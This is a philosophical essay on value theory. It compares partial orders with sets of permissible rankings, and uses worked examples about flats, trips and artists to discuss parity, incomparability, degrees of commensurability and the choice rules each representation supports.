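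A smallest realizer is a compressed code for a partial order. It reliably shows which options are better than which, but other patterns in it may be accidents of the code. In the alphabetical code, for instance, only two of the ten careers come first. In a toy example, Rabinowicz supposes that his three orderings of the six items are the only permissible ones. Item z never comes first in them, although nothing is better than it, and this affects whether z is a permissible choice. If the three orderings were only a code for the partial order, z's never coming first would be an accident of the code, because other linear extensions, such as z > x+ > y+ > x > y > u, put it first.

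## What does taking the intersection discard?

Seven different sets of total orders have the flat-hunter's partial order as their intersection. Each set contains only linear extensions of that partial order, which are abcd, abdc, bacd and badc. For the intersection to leave a and b unranked against each other, and likewise c and d, the rankings in the set must disagree about the order of a and b and about the order of c and d. Two of the six pairs of linear extensions meet this condition, as do all four sets of three and the full set of four.

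Flats a and c are quiet, b and d are central, and a and b are the two in good condition. Each ranking therefore combines a preference between quiet and centre among the good flats with another among the poor ones. The seven sets differ in which combinations they allow:

| Permissible rankings | Requirement beyond the four comparisons |
|---|---|
| abcd, badc | The same preference among good flats and poor flats |
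| abdc, bacd | Opposite preferences among good flats and poor flats |
| abcd, bacd, badc | Whoever favours quiet among good flats favours it among poor ones |
| abcd, abdc, badc | Whoever favours quiet among poor flats favours it among good ones |
| abdc, bacd, badc | Whoever favours quiet in one group favours the centre in the other |
| abcd, abdc, bacd | Whoever favours the centre in one group favours quiet in the other |
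| all four | None |

The first two sets have no ranking in common and impose contrary requirements, but they have the same intersection, which contains neither requirement. Someone who receives only the partial order can't tell which of the seven sets it came from.

The number of sets of rankings that give the same partial order grows quickly with the number of gaps. Suppose the flat-hunter finds two derelict flats, one quiet and one central, and ranks both below the other four. She now has three gaps and eight linear extensions, and 193 sets of rankings would give her partial order.

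### Counting the sets on three options

With three options, we can count every case by hand. There are six total orders, and each is either in a set or not, which makes 2^6 − 1 = 63 sets once we leave out the empty one. Three options have only 19 partial orders. The 63 sets fall on them as follows:

| Partial order | Number of this kind | Linear extensions of each | Sets giving each | Sets in all |
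|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total order, such as x > y > z | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| One option above two unranked ones | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One option below two unranked ones | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One comparison, such as x > y | 6 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| No comparisons | 1 | 6 | 39 | 39 |
| Total | 19 | | | 63 |

In the first three rows, a set has to contain all the linear extensions. In the fourth, where x > y is the only comparison, they are zxy, xzy and xyz. Only zxy places z above x, and only xyz places z below y, so a set needs both to keep z unranked, while xzy is optional.

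The traveller's values have this form, with x+ > x as the only comparison. Both of her sets contain y > x+ > x and x+ > x > y, but only one contains x+ > y > x. That ranking places South Africa above the plain Australian trip but below the Australian trip with $100 added. So adding the $100 can change which destination ranks higher in only one of the sets, but both sets give the same partial order.

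The first four rows account for 24 sets, which leaves 39 for the partial order with no comparisons. A direct count confirms this. The six total orders can be arranged in a circle so that neighbours differ by one swap: xyz, xzy, zxy, zyx, yzx, yxz and back to xyz. Each of the six possible comparisons holds in a different run of three neighbouring orders. For example, x is above y in the first three. A set's intersection therefore has no comparisons exactly when the set doesn't fit inside any such run. This excludes every single order and leaves the 3 pairs of opposites, 14 of the 20 trios (all but the six runs) and all 22 larger sets, for a total of 39.

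With four options, 16,777,215 sets share 219 partial orders, an average of more than 76,000 sets for each.

Taking the intersection loses no information only when the set contains every linear extension of the resulting partial order. This is the largest set with that intersection. If we know that someone permits every ranking that respects her comparisons, we can rebuild her set from the partial order alone. Of the 63 nonempty sets of rankings of three options, 19 are of this kind. Each of the other 44 contains some restriction that the intersection discards.

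### Why pairs are not enough

One might hope to recover the missing information by describing each gap more fully, adding for each pair of options which preferences between them are permissible. Rabinowicz shows with a small example that this is not enough. He compares two sets of rankings of the same three options:

- K = {xyz, xzy, zyx}
- K′ = {yxz, yzx, zxy}

In both K and K′, it is permissible to prefer either member of any pair, and no ranking contains a tie or a gap. So each of the three pairs has the same status in K as in K′. But the two sets have no ranking in common. Together they contain all six total orders, and K′ is K with x and y swapped in every ranking.

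They also impose opposite requirements. In K, the only ranking with y above z is xyz, so anyone who prefers y to z has to prefer x to y. In K′, the rankings with y above z are yxz and yzx, so anyone who prefers y to z has to prefer y to x. (The two sets also allow different first choices, because y never comes first in K and x never comes first in K′.)

Both requirements relate three options at once. Rabinowicz gives a more natural case, comparing the painters Monet, Cézanne and Mondrian. It may be permissible to prefer any of the three to any other. Yet Monet and Cézanne are much more like each other than either is like Mondrian, so reason might require anyone who prefers Monet to Mondrian to prefer Cézanne to Mondrian too. This excludes one of the six total orders, Monet > Mondrian > Cézanne. The other five have an empty intersection, just as all six do. If the requirement also holds with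 Monet and Cézanne swapped, Mondrian has to come first or last, and the four remaining orders still have an empty intersection.

Describing a set of permissible rankings pair by pair can lose a lot of information. Rabinowicz allows permissible rankings to contain ties and gaps, and counts 28 ways to order three options under these rules. The correct number is 29, made up of 19 without ties, nine with one tied pair and one that ties all three. There are therefore 2^29 − 1, or about 537 million, non-empty sets of permissible rankings. A single pair allows only four attitudes (preferring the first, preferring the second, indifference and having no preferential attitude), and so 15 non-empty combinations of permissible attitudes. Describing the three pairs one by one can therefore distinguish at most 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cases.

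### Links, conditions and excluded combinations

Filling one gap sometimes settles another. In the set {abcd, badc}, a preference between the two good flats fixes the preference between the two poor ones, and vice versa. Values often have links like this because a single consideration affects several comparisons. For example, when someone decides how much quiet matters to her, she decides it for both good and poor flats.

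A conditional requirement restricts one comparison only when another goes a particular way. If Monet > Mondrian > Cézanne is the only ranking excluded, anyone who prefers Monet to Mondrian must also prefer Cézanne to Mondrian, but someone who prefers Mondrian to Monet can rank Cézanne above or below Mondrian. The trios of flat rankings impose similar conditions.

A set of total orders can also exclude a combination of rankings without linking any two gaps. Suppose a town council plans a park and a library in each of three districts. It ranks both projects in a needier district above both in a less needy one, but it has no ranking between park and library within a district. Its partial order has eight linear extensions. The council might accept all of them except the two that favour the same kind of project in every district, because those would neglect either readers or people who want green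 space. The remaining six allow all four combinations of rankings in any two districts, but if the same kind of project comes first in two districts, the other kind must come first in the third. These six have the same intersection as all eight, so the partial order doesn't represent the council's concern for balance.

The partial order keeps only the exclusions that follow from its own comparisons, which are the unanimous ones. For example, it still stops the traveller from ranking both x above y and y above x+.

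### Degrees of commensurability

Gaps can also differ in how evenly the permissible rankings divide. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) observe that some hard comparisons are harder than others. We may have no idea whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Comparing Einstein with Schumann seems easier, though perhaps still not clear-cut, and Einstein was plainly a greater genius than Salieri. They propose to measure the difference by the proportion of permissible rankings that place one option above the other. An option is better if the proportion is 1, and "almost better" if it is just below 1.

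Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz illustrate this with four populations of music listeners, each much larger than the one before but with slightly worse music. The first population listens to Bach, the second to Strauss, the third to the saxophonist Kenny G and the fourth to the local army band. On every permissible ranking, having more listeners makes up for a slight decline in quality, unless the decline is from music to muzak. The rankings disagree about where that happens:

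- If only the band plays muzak: 3 > 2 > 1 > 4
- If Kenny G does too: 2 > 1 > 4 > 3
- If everyone but Bach does: 1 > 4 > 3 > 2

Two of the three rankings place population 2 above 1, two place 3 above 2, and two place 4 above 3, but all three place 1 above 4. Longer sequences can bring each step as close to unanimity as we like. With n populations and n − 1 rankings built in the same way, the share of rankings that agree on each step is (n − 2)/(n − 1). With a hundred populations, about 99% of the rankings agree on each step, yet all of them still place the first population above the last. The intersection keeps only the comparison between the first and the last, and discards the near-agreement on the steps between them.

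The example is meant to answer an argument that the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed. The argument begins with a population whose members have excellent lives and moves through larger and larger populations with slightly worse lives, each apparently better than the one before. It ends with the "repugnant conclusion" that an enormous population whose members have lives barely worth living is better than the first. If some of the steps are only almost improvements, the conclusion doesn't follow, and it is easy to see why people mistake those steps for real improvements.

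Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider this an advance on Parfit's reply but ask how we should choose between two options when one is almost better than the other. If all but one of the permissible rankings favour A over B, then plausibly we ought to choose A. The argument can then be repeated with "more choiceworthy" in place of "better". They also construct a second argument for the repugnant conclusion from weaker assumptions. They say degrees of commensurability can block it only by giving implausible weight to the badness of inequality. One population might then not be worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off.

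The second objection concerns population ethics and does not affect the definition of degrees. The first has wider implications, because if near-unanimity ought to guide choice, a chooser who has only the partial order lacks information she needs about how nearly the total orders agree.

### Proportions need weights

If we simply count rankings, the proportion that place one option above another can change when we add a third option. Suppose the traveller permits every linear extension of her comparisons. If her only options are x (Australia) and y (South Africa), there are two rankings, and x is above y in one of them. If we add x+, Australia with the bonus, there are three rankings, and x is above y in only one. If we instead add South Africa with a bonus, x is above y in two of the three. The proportion changes from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3, although the two original trips are the same.

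Hájek and Rabinowicz have a more general version that avoids this, though they introduce it for other reasons. Some permissible rankings may balance the relevant considerations more reasonably than others, and there may be infinitely many rankings, which would make counting impossible. They therefore assume a measure that gives a weight to each set of permissible rankings. The measure is formally the same as a probability distribution, but the weights represent how much consideration the rankings deserve. If the rankings of all possible options have fixed weights, removing x+ from the list only merges some rankings and adds their weights together, so the figure for x against y stays the same.

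A set of rankings doesn't contain these weights, though. Hájek and Rabinowicz say they "reverse-engineer" the weights from judgements about how the options compare. So the weights give a consistent summary of someone's judgements about what is almost better, but can't be independent evidence for those judgements. When there are infinitely many rankings, one option can be above another in a set of rankings with weight 1 and still not be better, because some rankings with a combined weight of zero disagree. To know which options are better, we need the set as well as the weights.

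Recording the proportion of rankings that place one option above another does not preserve the links between pairs either. If every ranking counts equally, {abcd, badc} and {abdc, bacd} give the same proportion for every pair, including one half for a above b and for c above d. But a is above b exactly when c is above d in the first set, and exactly when d is above c in the second.

### What survives

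The intersection keeps the comparisons on which all the total orders agree, and these remain transitive. It also keeps the gaps, which are the pairs that the orders rank differently. Every order in the set must be a linear extension of the resulting partial order, but the partial order doesn't show which of its linear extensions are permissible.

Decision theorists sometimes split this information into necessary preferences, which hold in every permissible ranking, and possible preferences, which hold in at least one (together, "NaP preferences"). *Linear extensions of a partial order and NaP preferences* (Suck 2023) argues that recent theorems about such pairs of relations follow fairly directly from results like Szpilrajn's. For sets of total orders, the partial order determines both relations, since p is possibly preferred to q exactly when q is not necessarily preferred to p. The flat-hunter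 has four necessary preferences and eight possible ones, those four plus both directions of each gap.

Possible preferences can't always be combined, however. If only abdc and bacd are permissible, it is possible to prefer a to b and possible to prefer c to d, but no permissible ranking contains both preferences. Possible preferences can also be intransitive. The traveller may prefer x to y, and she may prefer y to x+, but no permissible ranking puts x above x+. Suck suggests a probabilistic version, which would assign numbers to the possible preferences much as degrees of commensurability do.

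Representing values as a partial order assumes from the start that "better" is transitive, whereas starting with the permissible rankings lets us derive this from the transitivity of each ranking. Rabinowicz admits that this derivation is a weakness of his account. Many philosophers think "better" is transitive by definition, while the transitivity of a person's preferences looks more like a demand of reason, which she might violate. In a later article, Rabinowicz responds by reinterpreting preferring one thing to another as favouring it to a greater degree, so that preferences are transitive because "greater" is.

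### Is the extra structure an artefact?

The new account includes more information than Rabinowicz wants. Different assignments of degrees can produce the same ranking. For example, scores of 3, 2 and 1 rank three options in the same order as scores of 100, 2 and 1. As Rabinowicz remarks, we could disregard the extra information by treating assignments as interchangeable when they produce the same ranking.

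A defender of partial orders can treat sets of rankings the same way. On this view, the seven sets for the flats are seven notations for the same values, and taking the intersection discards only the notation. Rabinowicz gives this kind of caution some support by warning that a formal model can settle questions that the informal account left open, and so create spurious problems. Hájek and Rabinowicz also give it some support when they compare the exact numbers in their measure to the colours on a map, where the purple used for Australia represents nothing about the country.

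The reply is convincing when nobody can say which combinations are permissible. Someone who can't rank ten careers has no view about most of the ways of ordering them, so a list that included some and excluded others would be mostly made up. Even general conditions on a set of permissible rankings are often hard to settle, as Rabinowicz says. He reports a counterexample from the philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell to the condition that indifference is permissible whenever two opposite preferences are. One may prefer analytic philosophy to continental philosophy, or the reverse, but it seems irrational to be indifferent between them.

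The reply fails when someone can defend a link without mentioning the model. If the flat-hunter holds that the importance of quiet does not depend on the condition of the flat, she has a reason to permit only abcd and badc, and she could explain it to someone who had never heard of total orders. The requirement about Monet and Cézanne rests on how similar their paintings are. (Whether anyone could detect such links from a person's comparisons alone is a separate matter.)

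It also fails when each ranking belongs to a real person. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, mention committees and families among the groups whose preferences may be incomplete because their members disagree. The Pareto ordering of such a group is the intersection of its members' preferences. If a couple's rankings of the flats are abcd and badc, one partner wants quiet and the other wants to be in the centre. If they are abdc and bacd, each partner wants quiet in one kind of flat and the centre in the other. The Pareto ordering is the same for both couples, but the difference between them is a fact about what the four people prefer. In a larger group, the proportion of members who prefer each option is also a fact.

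People between these cases think some links hold but are unsure which. A single set of total orders can't express their uncertainty well, because each ranking must be either in the set or out of it. Including all the linear extensions would represent every combination as definitely permissible. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow the boundary of the permissible set to be vague, so that there are several candidate sets. A flat-hunter with no view about how her two gaps are related would need all seven sets as candidates, and the partial order contains exactly the comparisons on which those seven agree.

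## Can either representation tell parity from incomparability?

A gap in a partial order means only that neither option is better and that the two are not tied. Chang argues that some such pairs are incomparable, so no relation of value holds between them, while others are comparable and "on a par". Her standard example of parity is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems the better artist, and the small-improvement argument suggests that they are not equally good either. If Mozart had lived a little longer and written another Requiem, he would have been a better artist than he was, but that would not have made him a better artist than Michelangelo.

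That leaves the claim that the two are comparable. Chang defends it with what she calls the chaining argument, which Rabinowicz (2009) sets out in *Values Compared*:

1. Imagine a bad sculptor who is clearly a worse artist than Mozart. The two are comparable, since Mozart is better.
2. Improve the sculptor slightly, in one respect at a time, until he matches Michelangelo.
3. A small improvement in a single respect never turns an artist who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not.
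4. So Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart.

Step 3 resembles the premise of a sorites, the puzzle which concludes that a single grain is a heap because removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Chang restricts the step to comparisons that people make by weighing considerations informally, because a mechanical rule could produce a sharp break. For example, if a competition never compared artists in different divisions, one extra mark could move a sculptor up a division and so rule out a comparison that was possible before.

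Rabinowicz does not find this convincing, because informal weighing is where we should expect vagueness. The bad sculptor might clearly be comparable with Mozart while Michelangelo clearly is not, with unclear cases in between. No single step would then seem to turn comparability into incomparability, yet the conclusion would be false. Chang accepts that her case is incomplete until she rules out vagueness and ignorance, and she offers separate arguments against both. Rabinowicz leaves the dispute open and asks what parity would be if it existed.

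### Two strengths of norm

His answer builds on a 2004 proposal by Gert. In a tradition that goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, to call one thing better than another is to say that preferring it is correct. Writers in this tradition had always taken "correct" to mean that reason requires the preference. Gert pointed out that reason can also merely permit a preference, which is a weaker norm. (Requirement and permission are interdefinable, because an attitude is permissible exactly when reason does not require its absence.) Two people who know the same facts and apply the same standards could then prefer different artists without either making a mistake.

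Gert's own definition of parity adds the condition that the two options must compare in the same way with every third option. Rabinowicz drops this condition because it would exclude the standard examples. The condition implies that anything better than Mozart is also better than Michelangelo, which contradicts a premise of the small-improvement argument.

Rabinowicz's definitions assume someone who is familiar with both options and compares them in a particular respect, such as their merits as artists:

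- x is **better** than y if reason requires her to prefer x.
- x and y are **equally good** if reason requires her to be indifferent between them.
- x and y are **on a par** if she may prefer x and she may also prefer y.
- x and y are **incomparable** if she may not prefer either of them and may not be indifferent.
- x and y are **weakly incomparable** if she may have no preference and not be indifferent either.

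The last two definitions depend on the difference between being indifferent and having no attitude. An indifferent person is equally ready to take either option and chooses without trouble. Someone with no attitude sees reasons on both sides and cannot weigh them against each other. If she has to choose, she does so without resolving the conflict.

Rabinowicz argues that permission to have no attitude towards two items is not enough to make them incomparable. Similarly, we call something undesirable only if there is something wrong with desiring it, not merely because people are permitted not to desire it. He calls the relation that requires only permission "weak incomparability". It is compatible with parity, since someone who is permitted to prefer either artist may also be permitted to have no attitude towards the pair.

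Clear examples of incomparability are easiest to find among things of different kinds, such as a person and a state of affairs. It makes no sense to prefer one to the other or to be indifferent between them. Incomparability can also arise when a standard does not apply. Mozart was not a sculptor, so he is arguably not comparable with anyone as a sculptor. Among options of the same kind, Rabinowicz's best candidate is a tragic dilemma like the one in *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother must choose which of her children to save. Preferring one child seems as wrong as being indifferent. But he doubts that this is a good example, because the fault may be moral rather than a failure of reason.

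### What a gap can record

Neither a partial order nor a set of total orders can distinguish parity from incomparability, though they fail for different reasons.

Take any partial order with a gap between x and y. It is the intersection of at least two sets of permissible orderings:

- The first set has only one member, the partial order itself. The only permissible attitude towards x and y is then to have none, so they are incomparable.
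- The second set contains all the linear extensions of the partial order. Some of them place x above y and others place y above x, so x and y are on a par.

The partial order is the same in both cases, and so is every fact about which other options are better or worse than x and y. Rabinowicz draws the same conclusion from his definitions. We can know every pair for which reason requires a preference or indifference without knowing what it permits in the remaining pairs.

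A set of total orders can represent parity. If two orders in the set rank x and y in opposite ways, either preference is permissible. But the set cannot represent incomparability, because every total order ranks x above y or y above x, which makes at least one preference permissible. Every pair that the intersection of the set leaves unranked is therefore a case of parity. Allowing ties does not help, since an ordering that ties x and y makes indifference permissible.

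This loss differs from the ones that occur when we take an intersection of total orders. If we know that a partial order came from a set of total orders, we also know that all its gaps are cases of parity. The intersection doesn't discard the distinction between parity and incomparability, because the set never contained it.

To express both relations, we need sets of orderings that can themselves have gaps. Suppose we compare Mozart, Michelangelo and courage as objects of admiration. Rabinowicz suggests that we admire Mozart neither more nor less than courage, nor to the same degree. If the same is true of Michelangelo, there could be two permissible orderings:

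- Mozart > Michelangelo, with courage unranked against both
- Michelangelo > Mozart, with courage unranked against both

The two artists are on a par, and each is incomparable with courage. The intersection contains no comparisons, and neither does the intersection of all six total orders of the two artists and courage. But if all six orders were permissible, it would be permissible to admire courage more than Mozart.

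How much this matters depends on whether any of the options are incomparable. If no two flats are incomparable, the flat-hunter loses nothing by using orderings that rank every pair. She would need gaps in her permissible orderings only to record that she is also permitted to have no attitude towards some pairs.

### Fifteen relations between two options

Better, equally good, on a par and incomparable are not the only possibilities. Each of the 15 possible combinations of permissible attitudes towards x and y is a different relation between them. The last column of the table shows what the orderings in a set must allow, besides strict rankings, to represent each one:

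| Type | Permissible attitudes | Name | Must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prefer x | x is better | nothing more |
| 2 | prefer x, indifferent | | ties |
| 3 | indifferent | equally good | ties |
| 4 | indifferent, prefer y | | ties |
| 5 | prefer y | y is better | nothing more |
| 6 | prefer x, prefer y | on a par | nothing more |
| 7 | prefer x, indifferent, prefer y | on a par | ties |
| 8 | prefer x, prefer y, no attitude | on a par | gaps |
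| 9 | all four | on a par | ties and gaps |
| 10 | prefer x, no attitude | | gaps |
| 11 | prefer x, indifferent, no attitude | | ties and gaps |
| 12 | indifferent, no attitude | | ties and gaps |
| 13 | indifferent, prefer y, no attitude | | ties and gaps |
| 14 | prefer y, no attitude | | gaps |
| 15 | no attitude | incomparable | gaps |

Sets of total orders can represent only three of the fifteen types. Allowing ties adds four more, and allowing gaps instead adds a different four, so each gives seven in total. Allowing both covers all fifteen. A single relation that records which options are better and which are equally good can identify types 1, 3 and 5, but it cannot distinguish among the other twelve.

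In Type 2, no one is permitted to prefer y to x, so it seems right to say that x is at least as good as y, even though x is neither better than y nor equally good. Rabinowicz concludes that "at least as good as" cannot simply mean "better or equally good", as it does in the usual logic of "better".

Some of the fifteen types might never occur. Plausibly, if someone may prefer either of two options, she may also be indifferent between them. That would exclude types 6 and 8, although Braddon-Mitchell's example of analytic and continental philosophy counts against this condition. Type 6 is the only kind of parity that total orders can represent. So if the condition holds, a set of total orders is slightly wrong about every case of parity, because it represents indifference as impermissible.

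One might also think that it is always permissible to have no attitude towards options on a par. This would exclude types 6 and 7. (Rabinowicz writes "7 and 8", apparently by mistake, since type 8 already permits having no attitude.) If both conditions hold, only type 9 remains, and weak orders could not represent parity exactly either.

The first condition is easy to break by accident. In *Values Compared*, Rabinowicz adds an improved Michelangelo to the example and represents the four artists by three orderings:

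- Mozart+ > Mozart > Michelangelo+ > Michelangelo
- Michelangelo+ > Michelangelo > Mozart+ > Mozart
- Mozart+ ~ Michelangelo+ > Mozart ~ Michelangelo

These three orderings give the right intersection, in which each improved artist is better than his original and no other artist is better than another. Mozart is on a par with both Michelangelo and Michelangelo+. Indifference between Mozart and Michelangelo is permissible because the third ordering ties them (type 7), but indifference between Mozart and Michelangelo+ is impermissible because no ordering ties them (type 6). Nothing about the artists explains this difference. Adding two orderings would fix this, one that ties Mozart with Michelangelo+ and another that ties Michelangelo with Mozart+. The five orderings have the same intersection as the three, so checking only the intersection would not reveal the change.

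### Defining parity by betterness alone

The philosopher Erik Carlson proposed in 2007 that we can define parity using nothing but "better than". If he is right, a single partial order contains enough information after all. Rabinowicz reports the definition, which has two steps:

1. An option z is almost better than y if z is not better than y, but either everything better than z is also better than y, or everything worse than y is also worse than z.
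2. Two options are on a par if neither is better than the other, and some third option is either better than one of them and almost better than the other, or worse than one and almost worse than the other.

This sense of "almost better" is unrelated to the proportions of rankings that Hájek and Rabinowicz use. The definition correctly separates parity from equality. If two options are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other, so no third option can be better than one and only almost better than the other.

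In the example of the traveller's three trips, Australia with the $100 bonus (x+) is better than plain Australia (x). x+ is not better than South Africa (y), but it is almost better, because nothing is better than x+, so the first condition in step 1 holds trivially. So x and y are on a par.

Rabinowicz uses the same structure as a counterexample. The partial order allows x and y to be incomparable in his sense, meaning that every permissible ordering leaves them unranked, but Carlson's definition still makes them on a par. Rabinowicz's second counterexample has only two options, neither of which is better. They may be on a par, since it may be permissible to prefer either, but Carlson's definition rules this out because there is no third option. In the traveller's case, Carlson's definition would imply that Australia and South Africa stop being on a par if the travel agent withdraws the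 bonus.

The definition also implies that no two of the four flats are on a par. Flats a and b are both better than c and d, so no third flat compares differently with a and b, or with c and d. The flats in each pair relate to the other flats exactly as two equally good flats would. Yet if the flat-hunter may prefer quiet and may also prefer a central location, the flats in each pair are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense.

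These failures arise partly because there are so few options. Suppose the traveller can have any whole number of dollars added to or subtracted from either trip, and that a trip to one country is better than a trip to the other exactly when its bonus is more than $5,000 larger. Then Australia with $5,000 added is not better than plain South Africa, but every option better than Australia with $5,000 added is also better than plain South Africa. Australia with $5,000 added is therefore almost better than plain South Africa. Since it is also better than plain Australia, the two plain trips are on a par.

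Now suppose instead that no amount of money can make a trip to one country better than a trip to the other. However much money we add to the Australia trip, another dollar makes it better still, but no better than the South Africa trip. The South Africa trip minus a dollar is worse than the plain South Africa trip, but not worse than any trip to Australia. Both conditions in step 1 fail, so the plain trips are not on a par. In a rich domain, then, Carlson's definition marks a real difference, namely whether a large enough improvement to one option would make it better than the other.

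The definition in Rabinowicz's wording can still be fragile. If the bonus can be divided without limit, and a difference of exactly $5,000 is enough to make a trip better, there is no largest bonus that falls short. No trip is then almost better than South Africa, so the plain trips are not on a par under this definition. It is hard to believe that parity depends on whether the threshold is "$5,000 or more" or "more than $5,000".

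However many options we add, there will still be two sets that share a partial order, one containing only the partial order and the other containing all its linear extensions. Adding options therefore cannot by itself make Carlson's definition, or any other in terms of betterness, agree with Rabinowicz's. We would also have to restrict which sets of permissible orderings are possible.

One such restriction has some appeal. If reason requires a preference for Australia once its bonus reaches $5,001, it would be strange if reason also forbade any preference at $5,000. Parity allows a smoother change, in which fewer permissible orderings rank South Africa higher as the bonus grows, until none does. But this is much the same thought as step 3 of Chang's chaining argument, and it is open to the same suspicion that vagueness is responsible.

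Carlson does not assume that value relations are about permissible preferences, so he need not treat the mismatch as a refutation. If the domain is rich enough, someone who takes "better than" as basic can derive a useful relation from a single partial order, but that order lacks the information needed to tell whether either preference is permissible.

### What the orderings stand for

Rabinowicz's definitions assume that each ordering in the set is a preference that someone may have. On other readings of the set, the same gap has a different meaning.

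Rabinowicz compares his model with Chang's, which uses a set of utility functions, each representing a legitimate way of evaluating the options. Chang's model compares two options by the range of differences in their utility across these functions. If one function gives Mozart 9 and Michelangelo 7 while another gives them 6 and 8, the differences range from −2 to 2. Mozart would be better if every difference were positive, and the two would be equally good if every difference were zero. They are on a par if the range includes zero and other numbers.

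This counts type 2 as parity, since some functions tie the options and the others favour x. Rabinowicz objects that parity is symmetrical, whereas type 2 favours x. More seriously, utility functions rank every pair, so Chang's model cannot represent incomparability, even though she introduced parity by contrasting it with incomparability. Because the functions are evaluations and not preferences, she must also explain how opposed rankings can all be legitimate.

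On Sen's intersection approach, a gap in the ranking shows only that the value commitments or aspects behind the orderings conflict. Whether someone may prefer either option all things considered depends on which trade-offs are reasonable.

Supervaluationists use the set to model vagueness. They call each ordering a "sharpening" of "better" and count a claim as true if it is true on every sharpening. If the sharpenings are total orders that disagree about x and y, it is indeterminate which is better. Yet "one of them is better" is true, because every sharpening ranks one above the other. So Rabinowicz takes this set of total orders to represent parity, while a supervaluationist takes it to represent values with no gaps.

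| Each ordering is | If the orderings rank x and y in opposite ways | If every ordering leaves x and y unranked |
|---|---|---|
| a permissible preference (Rabinowicz) | neither is better, and they are on a par | they are incomparable |
| a legitimate evaluation (Chang) | neither is better, and they are on a par | cannot arise |
| a criterion or value commitment (Sen) | neither is definitely better | cannot arise |
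| a sharpening of "better" | it is indeterminate which is better | neither is better, and they are not equally good |

In the first row, opposed rankings represent parity and a shared gap represents incomparability. In the last row, opposed rankings represent vagueness and a shared gap represents true incompleteness, so a supervaluationist who believes that values are both vague and incomplete also needs orderings with gaps.

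Hájek and Rabinowicz combine the two approaches by letting it be vague which orderings are permissible. If every ordering in one candidate set ranks x above y but the orderings in another disagree, it is indeterminate whether x is better than y or on a par with it.

### Preferring one of two options on a par

Rabinowicz's reading faces an objection that he credits to Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud. Suppose a critic judges that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par as artists. She therefore denies that Mozart is better, but on Rabinowicz's account she may still prefer him. Rabinowicz originally treated a preference as a disposition to choose on the basis of reasons, so if she prefers Mozart, she seems to think the reasons in his favour are stronger. That seems to conflict with her denial that he is better. If it does, parity permits preferences that nobody who recognises the parity could coherently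 have.

The objection is worse if preferring Mozart involves judging him to be better. Both permissible preferences would then involve a false judgement. In *Values Compared*, Rabinowicz suggests that a preference might instead be more like a perception. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and Mozart might likewise seem better to someone who knows he is not. This removes the contradiction, but the critic's preference then resembles an illusion she has seen through, and it is strange to count such a preference as rationally permissible.

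A second reply appeals to the weights people give to different considerations. Rabinowicz supposes that several weightings are equally justified. The critic can adopt one that favours Mozart while recognising that another, just as reasonable, favours Michelangelo. The reasons for Mozart are then stronger on her own weighting, but she denies that he is better, because he would be better only if every reasonable weighting favoured him.

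Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value Relations Revisited*, instead treats preferring something as favouring it to a greater degree. The critic then has a separate attitude towards each artist, Mozart and Michelangelo, but none towards the pair. Similarly, someone can be fonder of her garden than of her car without ever having compared them. Since neither of the critic's attitudes involves a comparison, her preference doesn't conflict with her judgement that neither artist is better.

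Formally, each permissible state of mind assigns every option a degree of favouring. The degrees must be ordered, possibly with gaps, but they need not be numbers. An assignment ranks x above y if x's degree is greater, ties them if their degrees are the same, and leaves them unranked if their degrees differ but neither is greater. The permissible assignments therefore yield a set of permissible orderings, possibly with gaps, and all the earlier definitions still apply.

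The revision also makes incomparability seem less unusual. When preferences were understood as dispositions to choose, it was hard to see why reason would ever forbid someone to form one, except perhaps in tragic cases. Rabinowicz now gives the example of Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa. Both deserve admiration, but of such different kinds that neither degree of admiration is greater and the two degrees are not equal. If this holds in every permissible assignment, Newton and Mother Teresa are incomparable. Different kinds of attitude do not always prevent a comparison, since we might favour something we greatly admire more than something we only mildly like.

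If such cases are common, sets of total orders leave out a relation that often holds between values. But the example also shows that it can be hard to decide whether two items are on a par or incomparable. Admiration for a composer may differ in kind from admiration for a sculptor, much as admiration for a scientist differs from admiration for a nun. Someone could therefore accept all of Rabinowicz's definitions and still conclude that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. We can use the definitions to state the disagreement, but to settle it we have to judge which attitudes the two artists call for.

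Rabinowicz's new account of preference removes the essential link between preference and choice. He presents this as an advantage, because it lets people have preferences between things that nobody could literally choose, such as two composers. But it is a drawback when the critic has to decide whether to spend her evening at a Mozart concert or an exhibition of Michelangelo's drawings. If a preference is only a difference between two separate attitudes, permission to favour the concert more does not by itself give her permission to choose it.

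## Do the two representations permit the same choices?

Someone who cannot say which option is best may still have to choose one. We then need a rule for determining which choices her values permit, and each representation suggests its own. The menu is the set of options available on a given occasion.

If someone's values rank every pair, the natural rule is to choose an optimal option, meaning one that is at least as good as everything else on the menu. When there are gaps, a menu may have no optimal option. The traveller's menu has none, because neither Australia with the bonus (x+) nor South Africa (y) is at least as good as the other. Rabinowicz discusses two weaker rules:

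- Choose a maximal option, to which no available option is better.
- Choose a weakly optimal option, which at least one permissible ordering ranks no lower than any alternative.

The partial order is enough to apply the first rule, but the second requires the set of orderings. If the permissible orderings are all total, the weakly optimal options are those that rank first among the options on the menu in at least one ordering.

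Any option that comes first in some total order is maximal in the intersection, because a better option would be above it in every order. So a set of total orders never permits a choice that its intersection forbids, but the intersection can permit more than the set. For example, in each of the sets K = {xyz, xzy, zyx} and K′ = {yxz, yzx, zxy}, no comparison holds in every order, so all three options are maximal. Under the second rule, someone whose permissible orderings are K may choose only x or z, and someone with K′ may choose only y or z.

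The two rules agree if the set contains every linear extension, because the top-down procedure for building one can start with any maximal option. They often agree for smaller sets too. The seven sets of rankings for the four flats all permit the same choices as the partial order, since no menu of flats has more than two maximal options. If x and y are the only maximal options on a menu, every permissible order ranks one of them first on that menu. Some order ranks x above y and another ranks y above x, so each comes first in at least one order. The rules can therefore disagree only when at least three options on the menu are all unranked against one another.

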